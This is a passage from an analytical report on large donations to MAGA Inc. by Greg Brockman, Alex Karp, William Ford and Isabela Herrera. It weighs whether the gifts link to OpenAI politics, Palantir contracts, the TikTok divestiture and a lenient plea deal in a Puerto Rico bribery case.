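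The dispute peaked in June. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports, based on internal Slack messages, that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the policy statement for employees on the day of its release. About ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about how Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. He said that he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time."

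In July, a group of employees went further and announced that they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to oppose Leading the Future. That was less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had given, too little to offset the couple's spending, but it made public that people inside OpenAI would pay to oppose a group their president had helped found.

Outside the company, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT, partly because of the MAGA Inc. donation. By June 2026, it reported 700,000 pledges. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), from a trade site for the public relations industry, attributes the number to QuitGPT, which has an interest in a high count. People can also pledge without cancelling. OpenAI had announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so even if every pledge came from a different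 person who then left, the loss would be fewer than one user in a thousand. The loss would hurt OpenAI more if most of those who left were paying subscribers, but the pledge count doesn't show whether they were.

### The second $25 million

The June message to staff reversed a commitment that Leading the Future had announced on the Brockmans' behalf. The super PAC had said that the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February 2026 it told The New York Times to expect the second half by the end of March, but the money had not come by the end of June. Brockman did not announce the change publicly, and outsiders learned of it only when the Times reported it on September 30.

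Some accounts report the promised money as already given. Revolving Door Project's profile, dated July 9, 2026, says Brockman gave "at least $50 million" to Leading the Future. But Transformer's tracker showed $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans at the end of March, and Brockman's message in June confirms the $25 million total.

Lovely's headline credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down, and the Guardrails Alliance attributes his reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. His message partly supports them, since the only problem he mentions is the effect on colleagues. But the Guardrails Alliance is a rival claiming a victory. The payment was also more than two months late when he wrote, so he may have had doubts before the argument in June, perhaps because of the spending decisions he criticized in May. His words "at this time" left him free to give later.

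Leading the Future was not short of money after the loss. Andreessen Horowitz gave it a second $25 million in early 2026, and the super PAC had $51.1 million in the bank on March 31. Yildirim reports that it had spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms by the start of October. The reversal also did not affect the couple's gift to MAGA Inc. Brockman's apology to staff was about Leading the Future, which had embarrassed OpenAI in its own field.

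### Dealings with the administration since the gift

Brockman continued to receive invitations from Trump. In November 2025 he was one of about fifty American executives at a White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince, and he traveled with Trump to Japan that fall, according to Revolving Door Project. These invitations reveal little about the donation, because he had been at the White House twice before he made it and the president of a company as large as OpenAI would probably receive some of them anyway.

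In October 2026, Brockman and five other technology executives signed an AI safety agreement with Trump. They promised to accept independent audits and to prevent their AI systems from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. Its headline describes the commitments as in doubt because of Brockman's donation to Leading the Future.

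The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) takes up the same contrast but treats the charge of hypocrisy as less important than the contest over who will write the rules. That seems the better reading. A person can sincerely want audits and still prefer a federal agreement to a set of state laws, and Brockman's gifts, post and signature are all consistent with that preference. But state laws are the stronger safeguard, because a state can enforce them against an unwilling company, while a company that signs a voluntary agreement can usually walk away. Opponents of Leading the Future can therefore fairly object that its candidates would remove the stronger protection and leave the weaker one in place.

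MAGA Inc.'s monthly reports for 2026 narrow down when the couple could have given again. The January report names only two donors, Crypto.com's parent company and Matthew Moroun, a transport executive. The committee raised $1.5 million in February and $3.0 million in July, so neither month could include a second gift of $25 million. Receipts were large enough to include one in the months between. The committee reported $35.6 million in March, and the July report's running total implies about $65 million more from April through June.

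Revolving Door Project's July 9 profile of Brockman, which catalogs his ties to Trump, lists no 2026 gift to MAGA Inc. The committee's reports through May were due by then, so the profile would probably have included a large gift made in the spring. The June report was not due until July 20.

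## Alex Karp of Palantir: $1 million

Alex Karp co-founded Palantir, which worked for the US government long before Trump returned to office. He gave MAGA Inc. $1 million on December 12, 2024, according to *Karp, Alexander C*, a page on SomaliScan, which republishes campaign finance records. That was five weeks after the election and 39 days before the inauguration. NBC News reports that he gave another $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee at about the same time.

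Other wealthy people made similar gifts during the transition. CNN's Wright and Leeds-Matthews report in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election* that MAGA Inc. raised $18.3 million in the last five weeks of the year, so Karp supplied about 5 percent of that. Public Citizen counts 14 gifts of at least $1 million between the committee's formation and December 31. The committee disclosed the gifts at the end of January 2025, so Karp's was public before the new administration awarded Palantir any major contract.

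Karp could easily afford both gifts. Fortune (2025) reports that he had sold 38 million Palantir shares for $1.88 billion since the start of 2024, including $1.4 billion in the weeks around the election. The $2 million he gave to Trump's committees was about 0.1 percent of the $1.88 billion.

The ban on gifts from federal contractors covers Palantir but not Karp, and the company can still fund groups other than election committees. Moore (2025), in *Palantir Gives Millions to Reagan Library as Its Defense Contracts Skyrocket*, found that Palantir had given more than $5 million since 2023 to the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation, a nonprofit that is led by establishment Republicans and tries to shape defense policy.

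### Earlier gifts to both parties

NBC found that Karp had written many five-figure checks, largely to Republicans. The largest, a $90,000 check that nearly kept him off NBC's list, went to a fundraising committee tied to John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas. NBC dates it to 2023, but SomaliScan lists a gift of that size on November 20, 2024, and none in 2023. SomaliScan identifies the recipient only by number, so this may be a different gift. If it is the same one, Karp gave it two weeks after Trump's victory and three weeks before his $1 million donation to MAGA Inc.

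Apart from the $1 million and the $90,000, SomaliScan's entries for his federal giving in the 2023–24 election cycle add up to about $193,000 after refunds.

Older records show a more even balance between the parties. *Federal Election Campaign Contributions* lists $33,300 to the Senate Democrats' campaign committee and $32,600 to the House Republicans' committee, both between 2010 and March 2016. The list does not name its donor, but its figures match the ones credited to Karp elsewhere by its publisher, LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people. It also includes $10,000 to a Hillary Clinton fundraising committee in October 2016 and $5,800 in 2022 to Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, who later joined Palantir to run its defense business. Karp also gave $6,600 to Kamala Harris's campaigns for state office in California between 2012 and 2017.

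### Whether Karp gave to Biden's 2024 campaign

Several accounts describe Karp as a Biden donor, which readers could easily take to mean in the 2024 race. *Palantir’s CEO backs Harris* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes him on why he "cut Biden a check" but doesn't say when he did. Fox Business' *Billionaire tech CEO says he's 'not thrilled' with direction of Dem Party* repeats another outlet's description of him as a "major Biden donor."

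The Biden gift that public records support was for the 2020 election. LittleSis' *People Have Given To* lists $50,000 from Karp to the Biden Victory Fund, and the longer LittleSis list dates that gift to October 6, 2020. SomaliScan's data doesn't name recipients, so a smaller gift for 2024 is possible. But its largest entry before the 2024 election is $41,300, so any gift to Biden in that cycle was probably no larger.

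At a defense conference in December 2023, Karp called himself "one of the largest donors to the Democratic Party" and warned that he would switch if the party did not denounce campus protests against Israel. His disclosed federal gifts to Democrats are far too small to fit that description. He may have given to nonprofits that keep their donors secret, but there is no public evidence that he did.

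### Gifts since the inauguration

Karp does not appear to have given to MAGA Inc. again by the spring of 2026. A tracker run by Citation Needed, a newsletter that follows the technology industry's political spending, does not include MAGA Inc. among the 98 recipients of contributions from Palantir, its PAC and its executives between January 2025 and March 2026.

Karp's largest gift in the tracker is $100,000 on January 21, 2026, to Americans 4 Security PAC, a conservative super PAC concerned with economic and national security. Most of the others are between $5,000 and $20,000, and they went to both parties:

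- **Republicans:** $10,000 to the Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC for House candidates, and $7,000 each to Senators Lindsey Graham and Roger Wicker.
- **Democrats:** $10,000 to the Democratic Party of Virginia, and $7,000 each to Senator Mark Warner and Representatives Jason Crow and Jake Auchincloss.

Wicker chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon, and Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee. A defense contractor's chief executive has obvious reasons to want both senators to listen to him, whichever party he prefers.

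The Virginia State Board of Elections' *Large Contribution Report* (2025) records a $45,000 contribution from Karp to the political committee Spirit of Virginia on July 22, 2025, which is more than any federal gift the tracker credits to him that year.

### What Palantir sells to the government

Palantir's software combines data from an organization's separate systems so that staff can search and analyze it in one place. The CIA was an early investor and became a major customer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp was raised in a liberal household outside Philly* (2025). Much of the work that now attracts criticism began under earlier presidents. Palantir started working for ICE under Barack Obama, though the contract drew little protest until Trump's first term. During that term, the company also helped the government track the coronavirus and won an $800 million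 Army contract in 2019.

Three pieces of work stand out since January 2025:

- **Deportations.** In April 2025, ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for a system that helps it track immigrants for deportation.
- **The Army agreement.** In the summer of 2025, the Army signed a software and data agreement worth up to $10 billion.
- **Maven.** The Pentagon has raised the ceiling on its contract for this system, which combines military data and uses AI to help identify targets. Dardari (2026), in *Alex Karp Is Not Your Friend*, writes that US forces used Maven on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war against Iran.

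The $10 billion is the most the Army may order under the agreement. Palantir earns money only as the Army places orders, so the total could end up far lower. The ICE contract is much smaller but more politically charged, because it serves one of Trump's main policies.

The Inquirer also reports that Palantir had received more than $113 million in federal spending as of May 2025. That is about 1 percent of the Army ceiling, but it seems too low to be all of the company's federal income for the period, since Palantir earned $320 million from the US government in a single quarter of 2024. The $113 million probably leaves out some older contracts, or work that Palantir does through other contractors.

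How an agency chose Palantir matters more than the size of the contract. If several companies submitted bids and officials scored them, there would have been less opportunity for political favoritism than if the agency awarded the contract to Palantir without competition. Even a direct award would not prove favoritism, because an agency that already keeps its data in Palantir's software may find it slow and costly to change suppliers. Palantir had that advantage before Karp donated to MAGA Inc., and it is the main alternative explanation for the new contracts.

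### Revenue before and after the gift

Palantir's US government revenue grew faster after the gift, as expected if the gift had brought the company a large amount of federal business. But growth in its sales to American companies sped up even more.

The third quarter of 2024 was the last full quarter before the gift. Stocktwits' *Palantir Stock On Track To Open At Record High Following Beat-And-Raise Q3* gives Palantir's figures for that quarter, and Constellation Research's *Palantir US commercial revenue jumps 121% in Q3, ups outlook* gives those for the third quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports growth for the second quarter of 2026. All percentages are year-over-year changes.

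| Quarter | Growth in US government revenue | Growth in US commercial revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 40%, to $320 million | 54%, to $179 million |
| July–September 2025 | 52%, to $486 million | 121%, to $397 million |
| April–June 2026 | 90% | 149% |

Demand for AI software is a simpler explanation than Karp's gift for growth on both sides of Palantir's business. Commercial customers had little reason to reward a donation to MAGA Inc., yet their spending grew faster than the government's in every quarter shown. *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that US commercial revenue had passed US government revenue by the third quarter of 2026. The commercial figure had grown another 148 percent, according to the results headline on 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), which implies about $985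 million.

The acceleration also began before Trump won. Palantir's total revenue growth rose from 13 percent in the second quarter of 2023 to 30 percent in the third quarter of 2024, while Biden was president.

The comparison between Palantir's government and commercial revenue has limits. Winning prominent government work may help Palantir sell to companies, and the war with Iran may have increased military demand in 2026 for reasons unrelated to either AI or donations. Revenue figures are evidence against the idea that the gift transformed Palantir's federal business, but company totals are too coarse to show whether it helped with a particular contract. The whole $30 million ICE contract equals about 6 percent of what Palantir earned from the US government in one quarter of 2025.

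### The earlier example of Peter Thiel

Before Karp's donation, Palantir's co-founder and chairman, Peter Thiel, gave $1.25 million to support Trump in 2016 and then joined his transition team. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the company's government contracts "exploded" during Trump's first term.

Karp said in August 2024 that Thiel's support had hurt the company by making things "harder to get done" and bringing daily protests, and that he had told Thiel so. About 50 people demonstrated outside Thiel's house in 2017 over the ICE contract, and Palantir's employees were divided over that work. Axios' *How Palantir's Alex Karp went full MAGA* (2025), which draws on the journalist Michael Steinberger's biography of Karp, reports that Thiel offered to leave the board because he had become a public relations liability.

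Both accounts could be true, since a company can win large contracts while its politics make hiring and public relations more difficult. But Karp's own gift is harder to explain as routine, because he gave Trump's committees $2 million four months after complaining about the problems caused by a founder's support for Trump.

### Karp's explanations

Palantir did not respond when NBC asked for Karp's comment on the donation. The explanations he has often given in public are about his politics in general. Semafor's *Is Alex Karp for real?* describes a pattern in which interviewers ask about ICE, Israel and his apparent change of sides, and he replies with a forceful monologue on border security, support for Israel and the hypocrisy of the far left.

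Steinberger describes Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, as the turning point. Karp saw the campus protests that followed as full of antisemitism and blamed Democrats for tolerating them. He also told Steinberger that the party would not act on immigration or Iran. "I didn't shift my politics," he said, arguing that the parties had shifted theirs.

These reasons explain his break with the Democrats better than they explain the timing of the gift. Karp still supported Harris in August 2024, ten months after the attack, and had told an interviewer that year that he was voting against Trump. The most important political change between August and December was Trump's victory. A contractor who had publicly backed the losing candidate had good reason to repair relations with the incoming president, even if he had no particular contract in mind. That motive would also fit the inaugural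 gift, but Karp has never described either donation that way.

On an earnings call in early 2025, an analyst asked Karp about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's effort to shrink the federal government. Karp answered that "we love disruption" and suggested that Palantir would benefit, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. The Inquirer says Palantir played a key role at the height of DOGE's work.

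Karp changed his public emphasis again after Democrats made wide gains in the November 2026 midterms. He said that he had been a Democrat his "whole life" and that Palantir's products were "essentially progressive." The Washington Examiner reported the remarks under the headline *Palantir CEO Alex Karp signals shift away from Trump* (Zimmermann, 2026).

Zhang (2026), in *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is “Progressive” Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto*, rejects the claim and accuses Karp of courting Trump to win favor with the government. Her article, for the left-wing outlet Truthout, cites the ICE contract and a 22-point statement that Palantir posted in April 2026 as a summary of Karp's book *The Technological Republic*. Critics called the statement technofascist. Zhang also notes that Democrats were preparing to investigate corporate abuses in the new Congress, which gives Karp, as head of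 a prominent contractor, a reason to stress his ties to the party. Dardari had argued in May that Karp was never a leftist.

Karp has given to both parties since at least 2010, and he continued to do so after his $1 million gift to MAGA Inc. His donations are not very typical of either a lifelong Democrat or a committed Trump supporter.

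## William Ford of General Atlantic and the sale of TikTok: $1.25 million

William Ford gave MAGA Inc. $1.25 million on January 16, 2025, the day before the Supreme Court ruled on whether the government could ban TikTok. Ford runs General Atlantic, a New York investment firm that owns shares in TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, and he sits on ByteDance's board. The questions about his gift mostly concern whether TikTok could stay in the United States, and on what terms, whereas Palantir had dozens of dealings with the government when Karp gave.

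Ford joined General Atlantic in 1991 and became its chief executive in 2007. The firm manages about $130 billion, according to its profile of him, *William E. Ford*. He is also a director of the asset manager BlackRock and of the National Committee on US-China Relations. Wang and Wu report for Reuters that General Atlantic first invested in ByteDance in 2017, when investors valued the company at about $20 billion.

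NBC News describes Ford's earlier political donations as four- and five-figure sums, so his gift to MAGA Inc. was at least 12 times as large as any of them. He did not answer NBC's questions about it. The head of a firm that size has reasons besides TikTok to want a friendly administration, including taxes and financial regulation. But within days of giving, he publicly made ByteDance's case at the World Economic Forum in Davos, saying that TikTok intended to stay in the United States without selling its business and was proposing other ways to meet security concerns. Caixin published the interview on January 24 as *TikTok is Seeking Non-Sale Solutions to U.S. Ban, ByteDance Director Says* (2025).

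### The law and the Supreme Court

President Biden signed the TikTok law on April 24, 2024. ByteDance had until January 19, 2025 to give up control of the app's US business. After that date, app stores and web hosts that kept serving TikTok would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. Security officials had warned for years that China could use the app to spy on Americans or manipulate what they see. According to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026), TikTok's chief executive told Congress in 2023 that ByteDance kept at least seven years of US users' data in China.

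ByteDance could avoid the ban only through a "qualified divestiture". This required the president to find that the app was no longer controlled by a foreign adversary, and the deal to rule out any "operational relationship" between the US business and former affiliates still under such control. Under the law, a 20 percent stake held by owners in an adversary country counts as control.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17. That left ByteDance with no legal options, and its best hope was Trump, who would take office three days later.

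### What Trump had promised before the gift

In 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok and tried to restrict the app's US operations, but courts blocked the restrictions. He reversed his position in March 2024, while Congress was considering the new law, and promised during the campaign to save TikTok. Sherman (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, judges that the eventual deal fulfilled that promise.

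Ford's gift can't explain why Trump came to oppose a ban, because Trump had already held that position for ten months when Ford gave. The first delay came four days after the gift, but Trump had led voters to expect it.

But Trump had not said how long he would hold off enforcement, what kind of sale would satisfy him or who could take part. He settled those questions over the following year, and Ford, as a ByteDance director, had an interest in all of them. NBC does not report any contact between Ford and Trump about them. Ford may have wanted Trump to hear his views on the terms, or he may have simply wanted to support a president whose position he already liked.

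### Five delays

Trump put off enforcement five times. Sludge (2025) gives the dates of the first three orders, and Chain Store Age reports the last change of deadline.

| Date of order | New deadline |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 |

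In the first order, Trump argued that the law interfered with his constitutional responsibility for national security, and said he needed time to find a measured solution. *TikTok's Journey to the West*, on the corporate law blog The Race to the Bottom, summarizes that reasoning. The last order had a more concrete basis, since American and Chinese officials had agreed on the outline of a sale. Trump allowed 120 days to complete it.

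The legal objection is that the law permits only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the president certifies to Congress that binding agreements for a sale are in place. ByteDance did not sign such agreements until December 2025. Even if Trump had met the conditions in January 2025, the extension would have expired on April 19, nine months before the deal closed.

Trump instead used his control over the Justice Department, telling it not to enforce the law. Presidents have some discretion over which violations to pursue, but it is hard to justify suspending a statute for a year for everyone it covers on that basis. App stores did not immediately trust the arrangement, under which a later administration could have tried to collect the penalties. TikTok was missing from them for 26 days, according to *TikTok on the Clock*, an article in the University of Miami Law Review, so it did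 not return until weeks after the first order.

Each delay helped every ByteDance shareholder, including those who had given Trump nothing, so the delays are weak evidence that Ford's gift mattered.

### Who owns the new company

ByteDance and TikTok signed binding agreements with three main investors in December 2025. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, a day before the last deadline, as Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports. It created a company called TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC. An internal memo by TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, which TechInformed summarizes, set out the ownership:

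| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle, a US software company | 15% |
| Silver Lake, a US private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm | 15% |
| Other members of the new investor group | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

The closing announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, names eight smaller owners but not their individual shares:

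- Via Nova, an affiliate of General Atlantic
- Vastmere Strategic Investments, an affiliate of Jeff Yass's trading firm, Susquehanna International Group
- Merritt Way, which partners of the investment firm Dragoneer control
- Alpha Wave Partners
- Revolution
- the family office of the computer maker Michael Dell
- the family office of the French telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel
- the investment arm of a foundation set up by Yuri and Julia Milner

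General Atlantic already owned ByteDance shares, so Via Nova presumably belongs to the group with 30.1 percent.

A gift to MAGA Inc. was not required for a stake and did not guarantee one. MGX received one of the three largest shares, although as a foreign firm it could not give to a super PAC. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz each gave MAGA Inc. $3 million in the first half of 2025, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) names the firm among the leaders of the investor group in September, yet it is not among the final owners. Gifts could still have helped. Ford's firm and Yass's are both on the list of owners, while KKR, another ByteDance investor, is not, and the announcement does not explain how the parties chose the owners.

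### What General Atlantic gained

Before the deal, General Atlantic had an interest in TikTok only through its ByteDance shares. It kept an interest in ByteDance and gained a direct stake in the US joint venture. Ford remained on ByteDance's board, but none of the joint venture's seven directors represents General Atlantic.

Vice President JD Vance valued the joint venture at $14 billion, far below the $35 billion to $50 billion that many analysts had estimated for TikTok's US business, Fortune (2025) reports. The two valuations may not measure the same thing. Fortune noted that the price made sense for ByteDance only if the new company also paid it a continuing license fee. ByteDance would also keep the US business operations and hand over control of data, content and the algorithm, according to sources in Reuters' *ByteDance to Retain Control of TikTok US Operations*. A company without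 most of TikTok's advertising and shopping income should cost less.

The joint venture probably matters less to General Atlantic than the deal's benefit to ByteDance. At a valuation of $14 billion, the venture's entire 30.1 percent block is worth about $4.2 billion, and General Atlantic shares it with at least Susquehanna. In February 2026, Wang and Wu reported that General Atlantic was selling some of its ByteDance shares at a price that valued the company at $550 billion. At that price, 1 percent of ByteDance is worth $5.5 billion. The size of General Atlantic's holding is not public.

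The February price was 66 percent above what ByteDance had paid in a share buyback the year before. The end of the threat of a US ban probably explains some of the increase. But another sale had already valued ByteDance at $480 billion in November 2025, before the binding agreements, and the company had fast-growing revenue and China's leading consumer AI apps. One of Reuters' sources said General Atlantic decided to sell because some of its funds were nearing the end of their planned lives.

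The outcome was fairly close to the one Ford had described in Davos. ByteDance had to give up majority ownership, but TikTok's global business still runs US advertising, marketing and e-commerce. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, writes that the arrangement looks a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

### Whether the deal meets the law

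The administration says the joint venture is a qualified divestiture because Americans own most of it and ByteDance holds less than 20 percent. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* sets out this case. The owners add that the joint venture will retrain the recommendation algorithm on US users' data, keep it in Oracle's cloud and make its own decisions about content.

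Critics focus on the ban on operational relationships. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that advertising, marketing and e-commerce generate nearly all of TikTok's revenue, so leaving them with ByteDance's companies keeps a major relationship in place. The joint venture also licenses a copy of an algorithm that ByteDance still owns. After the closing, even the lawmakers who had passed the law seemed unsure whether the deal complied, Feiner reported in The Verge article *Congress doesn’t seem to know if the TikTok deal complies*.

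Based on the public terms, the critics have the stronger reading of the law, because a 19.9 percent stake meets only the ownership condition. If they are right, Trump accepted weaker terms than Congress had required, and ByteDance's investors benefited. That would be more relevant to Ford's gift than the first delay, because Trump had not promised any particular terms before January 2025.

China's export controls may also explain the weak terms. Its government has restricted exports of social media algorithms since August 2020, so it could have blocked a complete sale. Trump wanted to keep TikTok available in the United States, where more than a third of adults use it, and may have had to leave the algorithm with ByteDance to get any deal. The export controls don't explain as well why ByteDance also kept the advertising business.

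In July 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applied because the app now "functions independently of ByteDance," according to MediaPost's *Federal Employees Can Download TikTok On Government Devices* (2026). The department left each agency to decide whether to allow the app. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) ridiculed the opinion and accused Trump of effectively giving control of the app to friends. In August, Sunil's *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions.

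TikTok still faced federal enforcement. The same month, it and ByteDance reached a $400 million settlement with the Justice Department over alleged violations of the federal children's online privacy law. Viviani (2026) reports in *TikTok, ByteDance reach $400 million settlement with US Justice Dept* that the department called it one of the largest recoveries ever under that law. The sum alone doesn't show whether the government was tough, because that depends on what it could have won in court. In late August, some members of Congress were still asking about ByteDance's role in the joint venture.

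### The comparison with Jeff Yass

Jeff Yass had more at stake in TikTok than Ford and gave far more. Susquehanna, which he co-founded, invested in ByteDance in 2012, five years before General Atlantic. It owned about 15 percent of the company in March 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and another of its founders, Arthur Dantchik, sat on ByteDance's board. That stake was worth about $40 billion at the $268 billion valuation ByteDance had used in a recent buyback offer.

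Yass first gave to MAGA Inc. on the day of the Supreme Court's ruling, donating $1 million, and gave another $15 million on March 6, four weeks before the second delay. The two gifts made him the committee's largest individual donor in the first half of the year, according to NBC News' *Trump's super PAC raises a massive $177 million, bolstering his political influence*. Unlike Ford, he was already a megadonor. His political giving had grown from about $78,000 in the 2012 election cycle to $56.2 million in the 2022 midterms, more than three times his gifts to MAGA Inc.

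Yass was already a political donor, but Trump was a new recipient. The Keystone (2026), a Pennsylvania news site, quotes a researcher at LittleSis who says Yass once declared he would never contribute to Trump. The researcher calls the joint venture a "sweetheart" deal in which Yass's investment paid off. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing The New York Times, reports that Yass also gave at least $2.5 million toward Trump's White House ballroom while TikTok's future was undecided. That gift was undisclosed when the Times found it, and it would not have appeared in MAGA Inc.'s filings.

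Trump met Yass at a donor gathering shortly before he changed his mind and opposed a ban in March 2024, though Trump said Yass had not mentioned TikTok. There is no similar report about Ford. But both men gave to MAGA Inc. long after that change. Yass's total was still $16 million in the Brennan Center's February 2026 count, so he had apparently given the committee nothing more in 2025 after March 6, although four of the five delays and all the terms of the sale came after that date.

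Unlike General Atlantic, Susquehanna received a seat on the joint venture's board, held by Mark Dooley, one of its managing directors. Yass's larger gifts are one possible reason. Another is that Susquehanna was among ByteDance's earliest backers and had a very large holding, which would ordinarily give an investor a strong claim to a seat.

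## Isabela Herrera and Elizabeth Fago: donors whose relatives faced prison

Isabela Herrera and Elizabeth Fago each gave MAGA Inc. at least $1 million while a close relative was facing prison, and Trump later pardoned both relatives. Unlike the TikTok delays, a pardon helps only the people it names, and the president alone decides whether to grant it. These gifts are therefore easier to connect with a particular decision than Ford's or Karp's, although the timing cannot show why Trump granted the pardons.

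### How clemency normally works

Clemency is a president's power to pardon a federal offense or shorten a sentence without approval from Congress or the courts. Fortune (2025) explains that the Justice Department has long had a pardon attorney, whose office reviews applications and recommends some of them to the White House. The president does not have to follow these recommendations. Under the department's rules, people who want a pardon should wait at least five years after leaving prison, or after conviction if they received no prison sentence. The office can ask the FBI to investigate an applicant and can seek the views of the prosecutors and the judge.

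The wait lets officials see how a person has behaved since the crime. Fago's son applied before his sentencing, and Herrera's father received his pardon while his case was still open.

Fortune reports that by May 2025, Trump had departed from the usual process in many other cases. On his first day back in office, he pardoned about 1,500 people charged over the January 6 attack on the Capitol. A pardon outside the usual process therefore does not by itself suggest that a donation mattered.

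### The bribery case against Julio Herrera Velutini

Isabela Herrera's father, Julio Herrera Velutini, is a Venezuelan-Italian banker who owned Bancrédito, an international bank in Puerto Rico. In 2019, the island's banking regulator found dozens of transactions that the bank should have reported as suspicious, according to NOTUS's *Trump Pardons Puerto Rico’s Ex-Governor*. A top executive was personally involved in several of them.

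Federal prosecutors alleged that Herrera Velutini then offered to support the 2020 campaign of the governor, Wanda Vázquez, if she replaced the head of the regulator, George Joyner. Joyner later lost his job. According to NOTUS, prosecutors thought that Herrera Velutini's investment company paid political consultants to do opinion research for Vázquez, and that a new political committee was to help her campaign. They also thought he hired Mark Rossini, a former FBI agent, to deal with Vázquez because money linked to an American citizen would attract less attention.

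A federal grand jury indicted all three in August 2022, while Biden was president. Christensen (2025) reports in the news site Florida Bulldog that they faced seven felony counts of bribery, conspiracy and honest services fraud, which means using bribes to deprive the public of an official's honest work. Each defendant faced up to 20 years in prison. The judge refused to dismiss the charges, and the trial was due to start in August 2025.

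Herrera Velutini had added Christopher Kise to his defense by then. Kise, who was Trump's personal lawyer at the time, first appeared for him in court papers in August 2024, three months before the election.

### The first gift and the plea deal

Isabela Herrera gave MAGA Inc. $2.5 million on December 31, 2024, about 14 percent of what the committee raised in the last five weeks of the year. Her only earlier recorded contribution was $20 to Pete Buttigieg's 2020 presidential campaign, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Seeking Pardon, Foreign Billionaire Allegedly Funneled Millions to Trump Super PAC*. The new gift was 125,000 times as large, so she passes NBC's test by a far wider margin than Greg Brockman does.

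In May 2025, a senior Trump appointee at the Justice Department authorized a plea deal for Isabela Herrera's father, overruling career prosecutors who wanted a harsher outcome, according to a New York Times report quoted in Raw Story's *Banker's daughter floods MAGA PAC with millions*. Anonymous sources told NOTUS that the pressure senior officials put on the prosecutors handling the case started with Kise. Prosecutors took the deal to court in June.

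Under the deal, prosecutors dropped the seven felonies and each defendant admitted one misdemeanor involving an illegal campaign contribution from a foreign national, Herrera Velutini. The misdemeanor carries at most a year in prison, The San Juan Daily Star reported from the plea hearing, so the deal cut his maximum sentence from 20 years to one. A judge would probably have given him less than 20 years after a trial, but the deal still removed most of the prison time he risked.

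The judge, Silvia Carreño-Coll, criticized "the government's decision to shift gears at the eleventh hour" and complained that she didn't know the details. Campaign Legal Center, an election-law watchdog, reports that she called the deal "a slap on the wrist." She agreed on July 9 to accept it but refused to hold the plea hearings by video, according to MLex's *US judge to accept reduced plea deals for former Puerto Rico governor* (2025). The defendants pleaded guilty in late August.

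Isabela Herrera gave MAGA Inc. another $1 million on July 22, according to *Vázquez Garced Campaign Finance Case*, a page on a website about pardons. By then the Justice Department had settled the terms of the plea deal and the judge had said she would accept them, so the July gift cannot explain the deal. The December gift came early enough that it could have influenced the deal. But Herrera Velutini had hired Kise before his daughter gave anything, and Fortune reported in May 2025 that the department was changing its approach to public corruption and white-collar fraud. A connected lawyer and a more lenient department could have produced the same deal without any donation.

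### What the government and the defense say about the plea

The Justice Department has denied that any donation mattered. Herrera Velutini's lawyer, Alex Spiro, said in a press release that the evidence "did not support the allegations" (MP Publishing, *Julio Herrera Velutini’s Attorney Announces Dismissal of All Major Charges*, 2025).

Prosecutors, however, had told the court that they had a strong felony case and were choosing a misdemeanor anyway, according to NOTUS. The judge's earlier refusal to dismiss the charges also counts slightly against Spiro's account, although such a ruling decides only whether a case may go to trial. Prosecutors sometimes overstate a case they are about to drop, but the career staff would have had less reason to resist the deal if this one had collapsed.

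Vázquez also denied the bribery, saying that someone had pledged money but that she "didn't take a single cent," according to WTOP's *Former Puerto Rico Gov. Wanda Vázquez pleads guilty to campaign finance violation* (2025). Campaign Legal Center writes that the 2022 charges accused Herrera Velutini of providing $300,000 to a super PAC that supported Vázquez. Even if she received no money, agreeing to trade an official act for a promised payment can be enough for a bribery charge.

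### The January 2026 pardon

Vázquez nearly lost the deal because of her denials. On January 13, 2026, prosecutors told the judge that Vázquez was showing a reckless disregard for the truth and warned that they could seek a bribery conviction at trial if she broke the agreement. They were also asking for a one-year prison sentence, according to The San Juan Daily Star.

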